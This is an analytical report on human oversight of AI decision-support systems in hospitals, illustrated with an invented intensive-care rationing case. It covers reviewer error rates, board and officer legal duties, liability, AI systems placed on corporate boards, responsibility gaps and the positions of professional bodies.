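Small tests measure reviewers' performance only roughly. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. If they overturn 10 of 200 correct outputs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 9%, a range that includes the 6.7% at which review would stop helping in the first example. Planted errors should also be rare and resemble real ones. Reviewers who expect a mistake in every third case will look harder than usual, which inflates the measured catch rate.

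This method suits software that screens hundreds of applicants or flags complaints every week, but not closures or mergers, because a board may make only one such decision in ten years and nobody should plant an error in a real one. The board can instead rehearse with a past decision from another hospital. Someone outside the board chooses the decision, removes the names and builds a fault into the advice, such as travel times measured only in the daytime. Another group of directors gets a sound version, to test whether they reject good advice.

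There seems to be no published study of boards that rehearse this way. A few exercises a year would be far too few to estimate how often reviews fail, but they can show how a review fails. For example, nobody may have asked where the travel times came from, or one director may have noticed the problem but said nothing because the chair had already praised the plan.

### Teams as reviewers

A director who stays silent is a problem for the whole team, and teams already do much of the clinical oversight. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, point out that senior doctors in the NHS question juniors about their reasoning and that staff from several professions meet to agree on a patient's treatment. This questioning brings out information that a written recommendation may lack. But rank can stop juniors from sharing even relevant facts, and blunt questioning can make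 them more reluctant to speak.

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) describes how staff in breast cancer screening and treatment meetings make their actions accountable to each other and to their organisation. Explaining an AI system's output to one user does not replace this accountability. A chief medical officer who relies on the output still has to be able to explain it to the surgeon and the head of nursing in terms they can challenge.

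Adding reviewers helps only if they catch different errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), an analysis of errors by clinicians and language models, makes this point about using a model as a second reader. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if they work independently and their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they read the same summary and miss the same errors.

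Two reviewers can also do harm if either one can overturn an output alone. Suppose each independently overturns 5% of correct outputs. Together they overturn almost 10%, and when the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the final error rate is about 10.4%, slightly higher than the 10% without review. An objection from one reviewer should therefore trigger an investigation rather than an automatic reversal.

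When people share responsibility for oversight, each may leave the job to the others. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. To reduce this risk, a hospital can have one person check the data, another assess the effects on patients, and a third argue against the recommendation.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

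Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise poor systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output. That person may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using a system, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to democratic review before using the system.

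There is evidence, however, that staff can sometimes review algorithmic advice effectively. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the doctors answering exam questions, they had other information about the cases they were judging.

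Another reply is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail too. Johann Laux took this approach in his 2024 work on the EU's AI Act, proposing safeguards such as collective decisions and limited terms for overseers. Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry about an illusion of control, but treat it as a reason to test and improve oversight.

Green's argument is most persuasive when a hospital would not accept a system without human review. The case for using the system then depends entirely on that review, so the hospital should know how well it works before relying on it. A legal right to human review does not remove this problem, because requiring a reviewer does not ensure that the review is effective. If a supplier answers every question about errors by saying that a human makes the final decision, the hospital should ask what share of errors those humans catch.

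### Logs, override rates and warning signs

Besides the board's reasons for its decision, a hospital needs a record of the review itself:

- the output exactly as each reviewer saw it, including any ratings or warnings
- what the reviewer thought before seeing it
- which other evidence they looked at and how long they spent
- their reasons, whether they agreed or disagreed
- every objection, who dealt with it and what they did
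- what later happened, including in cases where the reviewer rejected the advice

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, does not by itself show whether review is effective. In the first example, reviewers who catch 60% of errors and overturn 5% of correct outputs have an override rate of 10.5%. Someone who rejected 10.5% of outputs at random would have the same rate, but the final error rate would be 18.4% instead of 8.5%. A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct outputs.

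Several patterns should prompt a closer look:

- approvals that take seconds, or arrive in bursts just before a deadline
- reasons copied from the system's own report
- a sharp fall in overrides after a manager sets a target or criticises a reviewer
- reviewers who can't open the underlying data, or never do
- objections that appear in emails but not in the official record
- planted errors that everyone approves

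If several of these appear, the hospital should stop describing the process as human review until it has found the cause. It may only need to halve the reviewers' caseload or drop a target. If it can't give them the time or the information to judge, it should stop using the system for those decisions.

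## Who answers for the decision

In an invented case, a severe winter flu outbreak leaves a hospital with more patients who need intensive care than it has beds. Its chief medical officer has drafted a rationing plan with an advisory system. Under the plan, the system estimates each patient's chance of survival and recommends who should get the next free bed, and the senior doctor on duty reviews each recommendation.

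Patients transferred from smaller hospitals often arrive without blood results on the hospital's computers. Shortly before the outbreak, the vendor changed the software to count a missing result as a bad one. Over four nights, the system ranks transferred patients too low, and four of them die waiting for a bed. On the second night, a nurse emails the chief executive that transferred patients keep being passed over for beds. He reads the email but does not pause the system.

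The board approved the plan, the doctor signed each refusal, and a college had certified the chief medical officer as a competent leader. Each may have to answer for something, but to different people and with different consequences.

### What the board has to answer for

Directors owe their legal duties mainly to the organisation, so a bereaved family would normally sue the hospital rather than its directors. Shareholders of an American for-profit chain can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Non-profit hospitals have no shareholders, so the state's attorney general usually takes that role. In England, NHS England can require a trust to change its leadership, and the Care Quality Commission can take enforcement action.

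The leading American cases come from Delaware, where about two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are incorporated. In one of them, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk and without having read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached their duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. A hospital board that approved a rationing plan after a short presentation of the system's output would be in a similar position.

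However, careless directors rarely pay damages. Delaware lets companies waive directors' liability for breaches of the duty of care, and US federal law protects unpaid directors of non-profit organisations from many negligence claims. Courts also generally don't second-guess business decisions made in good faith and with reasonable care. According to *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025), this protection is explicit in the United States and Germany, while in the UK and France it comes from procedural hurdles and the difficulty of proof.

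Directors also have a duty of oversight. The case that defined it, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors breach this duty if they fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Either breach requires bad faith, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so an honest mistake is not enough.

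Courts look harder at how a board oversees risks that are central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream, and the court let a claim proceed because the manufacturer's board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. The hospital's board would be exposed to a similar claim if it never asked who was being refused a bed. If it had asked for daily reports and the nurse's warning never reached it, the claim would be much weaker, because directors can't consciously ignore a warning they didn't receive.

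This rule may lead some boards to avoid testing their monitoring systems, because once directors learn that a system is missing risks, doing nothing can count as conscious disregard. Mojica (2026), in *AI In The C-Suite*, imagines software that detects only 40% of illegal payments, and argues that the directors might escape liability because they had a monitoring system, however weak. But a board that relies on software for monitoring and never checks whether that reliance is reasonable may also get little protection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The article recommends keeping records of tests, periodic reviews and who is responsible for responding. It also warns that a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a rise.

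Health lawyers expect courts to apply similar reasoning to hospital boards. On the American Health Law Association podcast *Health Care Corporate Governance*, Michael Peregrine estimated that directors spend 300 to 350 hours a year on board work. He feared that directors who couldn't keep up with AI would defer to managers and advisers. He also wanted managers to report warnings about AI to the responsible committee immediately and explain what the warnings mean. Manatt Health's *AI Governance Starts in the Boardroom* similarly advises hospital boards to agree with managers on who handles risk and when to escalate a problem.

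Directors can use AI themselves to question what managers tell them. But Bafus, Bell and Grasso point out in *AI in the Boardroom* that opposing lawyers may be able to obtain what directors type into these tools. They advise boards to set rules on which tools directors may use, what they may share and how long the provider keeps it.

### Whether software counts as an adviser

Section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers reliance on information from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose that person with reasonable care.

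Mojica argues that software doesn't fit any of these categories because it is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and it can't take responsibility for its advice as an expert can. Every case so far has involved information from people. California's statute has a similar list, and the National Law Review raises the same question about it.

The argument that a saved output is one of the company's records would be weak, because any chatbot's reply would then qualify once somebody saved it. Directors would have a better argument if the chief medical officer had checked the analysis, adopted its conclusions and presented them as her own, because they would then be relying on an officer. Mojica treats it as an open question whether the protection still applies when a human expert has relied on AI.

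The directors should therefore ask the chief medical officer what she checked herself. If she checked nothing, her name on the report adds little assurance. Losing the protection of section 141(e) would not automatically make the directors liable, because they could still show that they had informed themselves properly in other ways.

### Independent judgement in the UK

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may take advice and follow it, but each must decide whether it is right for the company. The board of a private hospital company therefore could not simply resolve to do whatever an advisory system recommends.

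The section has an exception for agreements that properly restrict what directors can decide later, and a vendor might argue that its contract falls within it. Section 174 would still require directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence in signing the contract. They must show at least the competence that anyone in the role should have, and more if they have special expertise. A director who used to build clinical prediction models should therefore be the one to ask about missing data.

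In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), a court disqualified three directors of Barings Bank after one trader's losses destroyed the bank. The judge held that directors can delegate work but must still supervise it, and must understand the business well enough to do so. The same reasoning should apply when directors delegate work to software.

NHS trusts are public bodies, not companies, so section 173 does not bind their boards. Directors of foundation trusts, which are more independent than other NHS trusts, have a statutory duty to promote the trust's success for the benefit of its members and the public. Directors who approved a plan they did not understand would find it hard to show that they had met this duty.

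### The chief executive, the doctor and the crumple zone

The chief executive answers to the board for ignoring the nurse's email, and he could lose his job. In the United States he may also have breached his duty of oversight. A Delaware court extended that duty from directors to officers in a 2023 case about McDonald's. It covers an officer's area of work, which for a chief executive is the whole hospital. The chief medical officer answers to the chief executive for not testing how the system handled missing results. If she is a doctor, she may also answer to the medical regulator.

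The doctor on duty is in the weakest position. She had a few minutes for each patient, and her screen did not show that any results were missing. But her signature is on every refusal, and the regulator could suspend her or end her career.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand with confusing information. They stalled the plane and 228 people died. Elish argued that blaming the pilots obscured how automation had left them poorly prepared to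 take over.

The same problem occurs in hospitals without AI. In 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis in Leicester under the care of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor. She was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed blood results. She also made serious mistakes. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. In 2018 a court replaced her suspension with removal from the medical register, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. The staff shortage and computer failure did not excuse her mistakes, but removing her from the register would not have fixed either problem.

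Hospitals can reduce this risk by assigning roles before an emergency. They should give responsibility for each kind of fault to someone with the power and information to prevent it. A doctor can be held responsible for ignoring a patient's notes, but not for an update nobody told her about.

She also needs a way to report that she no longer has the time, information or authority for a real review. If she reports at 2 a.m. that she has twenty recommendations to check in an hour, the executive on call should have to send another reviewer, switch to a simpler rule or take responsibility in writing for carrying on. This would not excuse a doctor who noticed that transferred patients were being disadvantaged and kept signing off on the recommendations.

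### When the families sue

Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and they can also be negligent themselves. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a plaster cast cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the hospital itself could be liable for having too few trained nurses to recognise the danger and for not reviewing his treatment.

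Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). It held that hospitals must adopt and enforce adequate rules for patients' care, but that a patient must show the hospital knew, or should have known, about the fault. The nurse's email would be important evidence of this for deaths on the third and fourth nights.

English law can also hold a health authority liable for an unsafe system. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority*, the second twin was born more than an hour after the first because the hospital was split between two sites and no suitable obstetrician came in time. The Court of Appeal held the health authority liable for the child's injuries. The families in the flu case could similarly argue that nobody had provided a reliable way to get blood results for transferred patients.

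Families would still have to prove that the error caused the deaths. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of recovery from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded the patient nothing for the lost chance because he would probably not have recovered even without the mistake. A family whose relative had a 45% chance of survival in intensive care would face the same obstacle. Rationing plans usually refuse beds to people with low chances of survival, so the people they harm are often the least able to win compensation in England. Some American states do allow compensation for a lost chance.

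An emergency can limit liability further. In April 2020, New York gave hospitals broad immunity for care during the covid pandemic, then repealed it a year later. In the UK, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does not cover public authorities' policy decisions, including those about allocating public resources. The choice to favour patients with the best chance of survival is probably excluded, but a failure to check for missing blood results may not be.

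### What the vendor and the college may owe

The vendor answers to the hospital under their contract, which may leave the hospital with most of the cost. Ross Koppel and David Kreda (2009) found that vendors of health records software used "hold harmless" clauses to pass liability for the software's faults to hospitals and doctors. In the flu case, the vendor could defend itself by pointing out that a doctor approved every recommendation.

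The families could also sue the vendor directly. American courts disagree on when software counts as a product, which matters because claims over defective products don't always require proof of negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by its own update. If a manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

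The college answers to employers, and to any body that accredits its programme, for whether the chief medical officer met its published standard, and it could lose that accreditation. It doesn't answer for everything she does later, and families would find it difficult to sue. But courts have occasionally held certifying bodies liable to strangers. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court held that an association of blood banks owed a duty of care to a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion, because blood banks relied on its safety standards. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that people who certify a light aircraft as safe owe a duty of care to its passengers.

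In both cases, the certifiers' work concerned the physical thing that caused the harm. The link between a leadership exam and a missing blood result is much weaker. The college would be more exposed to liability if it had told hospitals that its certificate showed a doctor could safely design a rationing plan.

### Sharing accountability without losing it

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that doctors now carry too much of the risk. Patients experience care as one service, but the people who collect data, build models and treat patients answer to different authorities, and no authority oversees them all. The paper would keep accountability separate for each product, such as the data or the model, and for the process behind it. It proposes that health professionals and the team that developed the AI be jointly accountable for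 the decision itself.

Bagave and colleagues argue that a doctor who can't see how a system reached its result has less knowledge and control, so it is unfair to make her answer for it alone. They also expect joint accountability to make the two groups share information and stop looking for scapegoats. They acknowledge that they have not tested the framework in practice and that it is still unclear how much accountability the groups should share.

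The objection to making everyone accountable is that it may then be impossible to get an answer from anyone. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When patients die, the vendor can say that the hospital chose to use the system, the hospital can say that a doctor reviewed the output, and the doctor can blame the software. Each statement is true, but the families still don't have an explanation for the deaths.

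The law already has a way to share liability without this result. Under joint and several liability, which applies in England and some American states, an injured person can recover all the damages from any one of the parties responsible for the same harm. If a court awards £1 million and attributes 40% of the fault to the vendor, the families can collect the full £1 million from the hospital. The hospital must then try to recover £400,000 from the vendor.

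A hospital could handle explanations in the same way, by giving families one named person who has to explain the whole decision, including the vendor's part in it, and who can demand answers from everyone else. Bagave and colleagues' proposal is most useful for the investigation that person would rely on, because the vendor and the doctors would both have to help find the fault.

### Software with a seat on the board

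Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that it had given a program called VITAL a seat on its board and a vote on investments. VITAL was never legally a director, and the human directors treated it as an observer. But managing partner Dmitry Kaminskiy later said the board had agreed not to invest without VITAL's support, which gave the program something close to a veto. He also credited VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped projects, although there is no independent evidence for this.

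International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, created the post of AI observer for a system called Aiden Insight. The system follows board discussions live and offers data and recommendations, according to *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025). Observers normally have no vote, so IHC's directors remain responsible for what the board decides.

Kazakhstan's government went further in September 2025, when it put an AI system called SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund of which it is the only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The prime minister chaired SKAI's first meeting, which reviewed the fund's nine-month results, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas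 Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

It is doubtful whether SKAI can legally be a director. Under Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies*, only an individual may sit on a board, and directors may not transfer their functions. The fund pointed to a separate law that lets the government elect the fund's board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, replied that this law covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. He also asked who signs SKAI's ballot when the board votes without meeting, since a person who signs for it may be exercising a director's functions. He advised investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part.

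The question about ballots is practical because SKAI must have taken part in at least one absentee vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings after its election. Only five of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were in person, so at least two of the seven were absentee votes, and SKAI missed only one meeting.

Official descriptions of SKAI's status also differ. Samruk-Kazyna told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But the fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI among eight board members and counts only four of them, all human, as independent. A draft listing document for Kazakhstan's railway company, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange, calls SKAI an additional member "on a pilot basis".

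There seems to be no public record of how SKAI has voted or whether it has changed a decision. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes SKAI's purpose as providing analysis to help the board make better-informed decisions. *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, also from Samruk-Kazyna, says the fund wants its companies to make up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. Fergana News, a regional news site, asked whether SKAI's appointment was a publicity stunt.

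SKAI has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or make it pay damages. If the seven human members split four to three and SKAI sides with the three, its vote turns a majority into a tie, and nobody can hold it accountable for that. A hospital can get the same analysis from software that has no vote.

### A responsibility table for the rationing plan

A hospital should complete a table like this one before it uses the plan, naming a person and a deputy for each title. The entries here are for the invented hospital, and nobody seems to have tested such a table in a real surge.

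| Task | Who answers | What they need | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whom the plan favours | Board | Several options, and the views of staff and patients | Regulator or attorney general | Intervention, or replacement of directors |
| Start, pause and stop the plan | Chief executive | Daily figures on beds, refusals and deaths | Board | Loss of pay or post |
| Test the system before use | Chief medical officer | Past patients' records, including incomplete ones | Chief executive; medical regulator if a doctor | Loss of post; professional sanctions |
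| Decide each patient's place | Doctor on duty | The patient's notes, a warning about missing data, time and power to overrule | Chief medical officer and medical regulator | Retraining or professional sanctions |
| Look for patterns in refusals | Head of patient safety | Full logs, and power to pause the system | Board's quality committee | Disciplinary action |
| Maintain the software and report changes | Vendor's named safety lead | Reports of errors from the hospital | Hospital, under the contract; courts | Damages, or loss of the contract |
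| Certify the chief medical officer | College | Evidence that its exam supports its claims | Accrediting body and employers | Loss of accreditation |

With this table, the nurse would have known to send her warning to the head of patient safety, who could have paused the system that night. The doctor would have seen that the blood results were missing. If the head of patient safety had received the warning and done nothing, nobody could reasonably have blamed the doctor for that.

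The vendor's responsibilities depend on its contract with the hospital. The hospital should receive a log of every recommendation, including the data behind it, the time and the software version. It should store the logs itself, in a form its staff can read without the vendor's help, for as long as patients can sue. In England, an injured child can usually bring a claim until the age of 21, so the hospital may need to keep some logs for two decades.

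The vendor should give at least 30 days' written notice of any change that could affect a ranking, and keep the old version available during that period. With that notice, the chief medical officer could have run last winter's patients through both versions and seen the transferred patients drop in the ranking. During a surge, the vendor should change nothing without the hospital's written consent, except for urgent security repairs, which it should report the same day.

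The contract also needs an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. The vendor should cover claims caused by defects, unannounced changes or false statements about testing. The hospital should bear claims that arise because it ignored a warning or used the system for a purpose the contract excludes.

A low limit on the vendor's liability can remove most of the indemnity's value. Suppose the vendor's share of a £1 million award is £400,000, but the contract limits its liability to one year's fees of £120,000. The hospital pays £880,000 instead of £600,000. The limit should reflect the harm the system could do, and the vendor should carry enough insurance to cover it. The contract should also require the vendor to send someone who can explain the software to an inquest or the families.

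## Which decisions a person must make

In the flu case, software recommended who should get the next intensive care bed, and a doctor signed each refusal. The hospital could instead have let the software assign the beds without a doctor and named an executive to answer for the results. A reserved decision is one that a named person or body must make and may not hand to software. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about which decisions to reserve. Their answers fall into three main groups, which this report calls the reasons view, the outcomes view and the delegation view.

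### The reasons view

On the reasons view, a person must make some decisions because a hospital owes those affected an explanation from someone they can blame, remove from office or expect to apologize. If a daughter asks why her father did not get a bed, the doctor who refused him can explain the decision, listen to what she knows about her father, and admit a mistake. If a chatbot generates an apology, nobody has admitted a mistake or promised to act differently.

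The Star's *AI can recommend; humans must decide* (2026) describes an unconscious patient for whom an AI system recommends withdrawing life support. The doctors find the analysis sound, but the decision still feels incomplete to them because the question of responsibility remains. Truscott (2025) similarly argues in *When AI Sees, Yet Cannot Judge* that care is about what is right as well as what works. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that how someone reaches a decision can matter as well as the result, so a defendant may reasonably want a human judge even if software would choose equally good sentences.

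A person can make a decision without explaining it. RACMA's board, for example, can refuse fellowship without giving reasons. The argument therefore supports a right to reasons from a person, which is more demanding than a right to have a person sign the decision. It also allows fixed rules, such as the pass rule for RACMA's oral exam, as long as the people who wrote them will defend them to those affected.

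### The outcomes view

On the outcomes view, requiring a human decision leads to more deaths wherever software does better. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients who get a bed survive when doctors choose them, 64 survive when software does, and patients without a bed die either way. Keeping the doctors in charge then means four more deaths for every 100 beds. The families of those four will probably never find out that their relatives could have lived, so they won't ask for reasons, but they have lost as much as a family whose relative the software refused.

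In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined four justifications for a legal right to have a person decide, including people's interest in getting reasons. He concluded that none of them supports a general right, and that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would usually deal better with worries about fairness and privacy. KevinMD's *Why AI must support not replace human intuition in health care* (2025) warns against surrendering clinical judgement to software, but accepts that ignoring a validated model may do harm.

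The outcomes view gives a reason to remove the doctor only if someone has shown that the software is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 60% to 64%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients under each arrangement. A group of large hospitals might manage that over several winters, but one hospital can't do it during a surge.

### The delegation view

On the delegation view, a person may hand a decision to software if she chose the system knowingly, can stop it, and accepts the consequences in advance. Doctors have begun to do something like this. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests within limits that a clinician sets, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), conference slides that cite a press release.

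Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed a stricter version for soldiers in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, in which a commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons caused under her command. Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejected this in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, but argued that people can make themselves answerable for such harm, even after it has happened. Kiener's version suits hospitals better, because a chief executive can promise to face the families and explain what went wrong without becoming guilty of a fault he could not have known about.

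In the flu case, the hospital had knowingly chosen an earlier version of the software, but nobody there had chosen the version that counted missing results as bad. The chief executive could have stopped the system on the second night and didn't, so anyone with the power to stop a system also needs a duty to do so. A deeper objection is that the person who accepts the consequences may lose his job, while patients, whom nobody asked, may lose their lives.

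### Is there a responsibility gap?

All three views depend partly on whether someone is responsible when software causes harm. Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and neither the maker nor the operator can always predict what a machine that learns will do. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

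Suppose the vendor had changed nothing and everyone had tested the software properly, but the software had learned to rank patients with a rare lung disease too low, and no reasonable test would have revealed this. If four of these patients died waiting for beds, it would be hard to find anyone to blame. The flu case is different because the vendor knew about the update and the chief executive read the warning.

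A college that refuses a candidate a leadership certificate has less excuse. A language model may mark down her simulated board meeting for reasons nobody could have predicted, but the college had weeks to ask an examiner to watch the recording before it failed her. It is responsible for skipping that step even if it could not foresee the mark.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divided the problem into four connected ones. Here they are, with examples from the two cases:

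| Gap | What is missing | Refusing a certificate | Rationing intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Unlikely, because the college had time to check | Possible, if nobody could have found the fault |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to each other | An examiner can't tell the candidate why she failed | The doctor can't tell a nurse why she refused a patient |
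| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from public bodies | Serious if hospitals treat the certificate as a licence | The hospital can't tell the public how it chooses |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duties and act on them | Examiners stop watching the recordings | Nobody looks for patterns in the refusals |

In the original flu case, several people deserved blame, but active responsibility was missing. Punishing them would not have helped the patients who had already died. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the software and the organisation around it for "meaningful human control". The system should respond to the reasons that matter to people, and an investigator should be able to trace each outcome to someone who understood the system and their responsibility for it.

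Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding one another responsible are varied and flexible enough to cover harm caused by AI. After the deaths from the rare lung disease, for example, the families could still demand an explanation, compensation and a change to the software. Peter Königs questioned in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) when these gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. Patients already die from side effects that no drug trial could have detected, and most people accept that such a death can be nobody's fault.

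These arguments are persuasive about blame but less so about explanation. A hospital can compensate a family and apologise for a death it cannot explain, but the family still won't know why their relative did not get a bed. Similarly, a candidate can get her exam fee back without ever learning what she did wrong.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) argued that responsibility gaps can have an advantage. He held that some choices are tragic because every option does serious wrong, and that handing some of them to machines can spare people the burden of making them. Rationing intensive care is an obvious example, since a doctor who turns patients away may think about them for years. But her distress also gives her a reason to demand more beds. If software made these decisions and no one was distressed by them, a hospital could run short of beds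 every winter without anyone objecting. Danaher's argument also doesn't justify a college letting software decide whether to fail a candidate, because that decision is unpleasant but not tragic.

### What the professional bodies require

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement in October 2025 under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care and must have final authority over them. The physician must also always bear final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment.

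The same statement calls for liability in proportion to each party's role. It also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, though always under human accountability. That independence is hard to reconcile with requiring a doctor to review every output.

Patients should also be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment. In a surge, a hospital could then use different standards to judge two patients who need the same bed. Many patients would be unconscious and unable to ask.

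The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), still listed as current policy in September 2026, holds doctors ultimately responsible for how they use AI. It expects them to have a reason for following an AI tool's advice as well as for rejecting it. A doctor who simply does what the software recommends may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. The FSMB would not ban "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex to follow, but a doctor who uses one must still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its recommendation and explain why following or ignoring it was good care.

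In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a workgroup on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. Utah is already running a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. According to a letter from 11 organisations, published by the consumer group Public Citizen in July 2026, the state's AI office went ahead with the pilot even though the medical licensing board had called for its suspension.

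In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that demand transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or insurance coverage (Physicians Practice, 2026). AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a more radical proposal, asked the association to draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. It also sought a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling AI "providers" to get their own licences.

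### Whether the clinical rules extend to management

Most of these rules concern the care of individual patients. The WMA requires a physician's review for clinical care but only "appropriate human oversight" for administrative uses. State medical boards can discipline doctors but not chief executives who aren't doctors. The AMA's policies cover insurers as well as clinicians, but a coverage decision is still about one patient's treatment.

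The World Health Organization (WHO) has addressed management more directly. In its 2021 guidance on AI, it asks that people remain in control of health-care systems as well as medical decisions. In June 2026, WHO noted that the policy debate had focused on clinical care. Its discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) covers how governments and health services make policy, and lists health managers among its intended readers.

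The WHO paper advises putting augmenting people's work ahead of automating it. People should still choose the questions, decide how far to trust the evidence, interpret the results in their own setting and settle the ethical issues, according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*. WHO also warns that software may pursue measurable objectives too hard, and that a policy can lose legitimacy if the people it affects are excluded. Both risks are obvious in a decision to close a hospital. The text is a discussion paper, so hospitals don't have to follow it.

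Some of the reasons for the clinical rules apply even more strongly to management. For example, the need for someone to answer for a decision is greater when closing an emergency department affects thousands of patients than when a prescription affects one. The clinical rules also rest on doctors' training and licensing, but that reason is weaker for chief executives, who need no licence and whose skill is much harder to test. A board's right to close a hospital comes mainly from the law and from those who appointed the board, so software would lack that right however accurate its forecasts were.

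The FSMB's requirement to give reasons for following advice would work equally well for a board, but its method of setting the level of scrutiny would not. Under that method, scrutiny increases as software comes closer to practising medicine. Planning bed numbers is nothing like treating a patient, yet a mistake in the plan can harm more people than a wrong prescription.

Another FSMB report from May 2026 covers commercial pressure on doctors, not AI, but its reasoning is relevant. According to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, accountability for patients' welfare extends to organisations that set productivity expectations or otherwise influence care. The FSMB wants enforcement to focus on whoever designed an improper arrangement, rather than mainly on the employed doctors who work under it. On that reasoning, an investigation of the flu deaths should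 start with the executives who approved the plan before turning to the doctor on duty.

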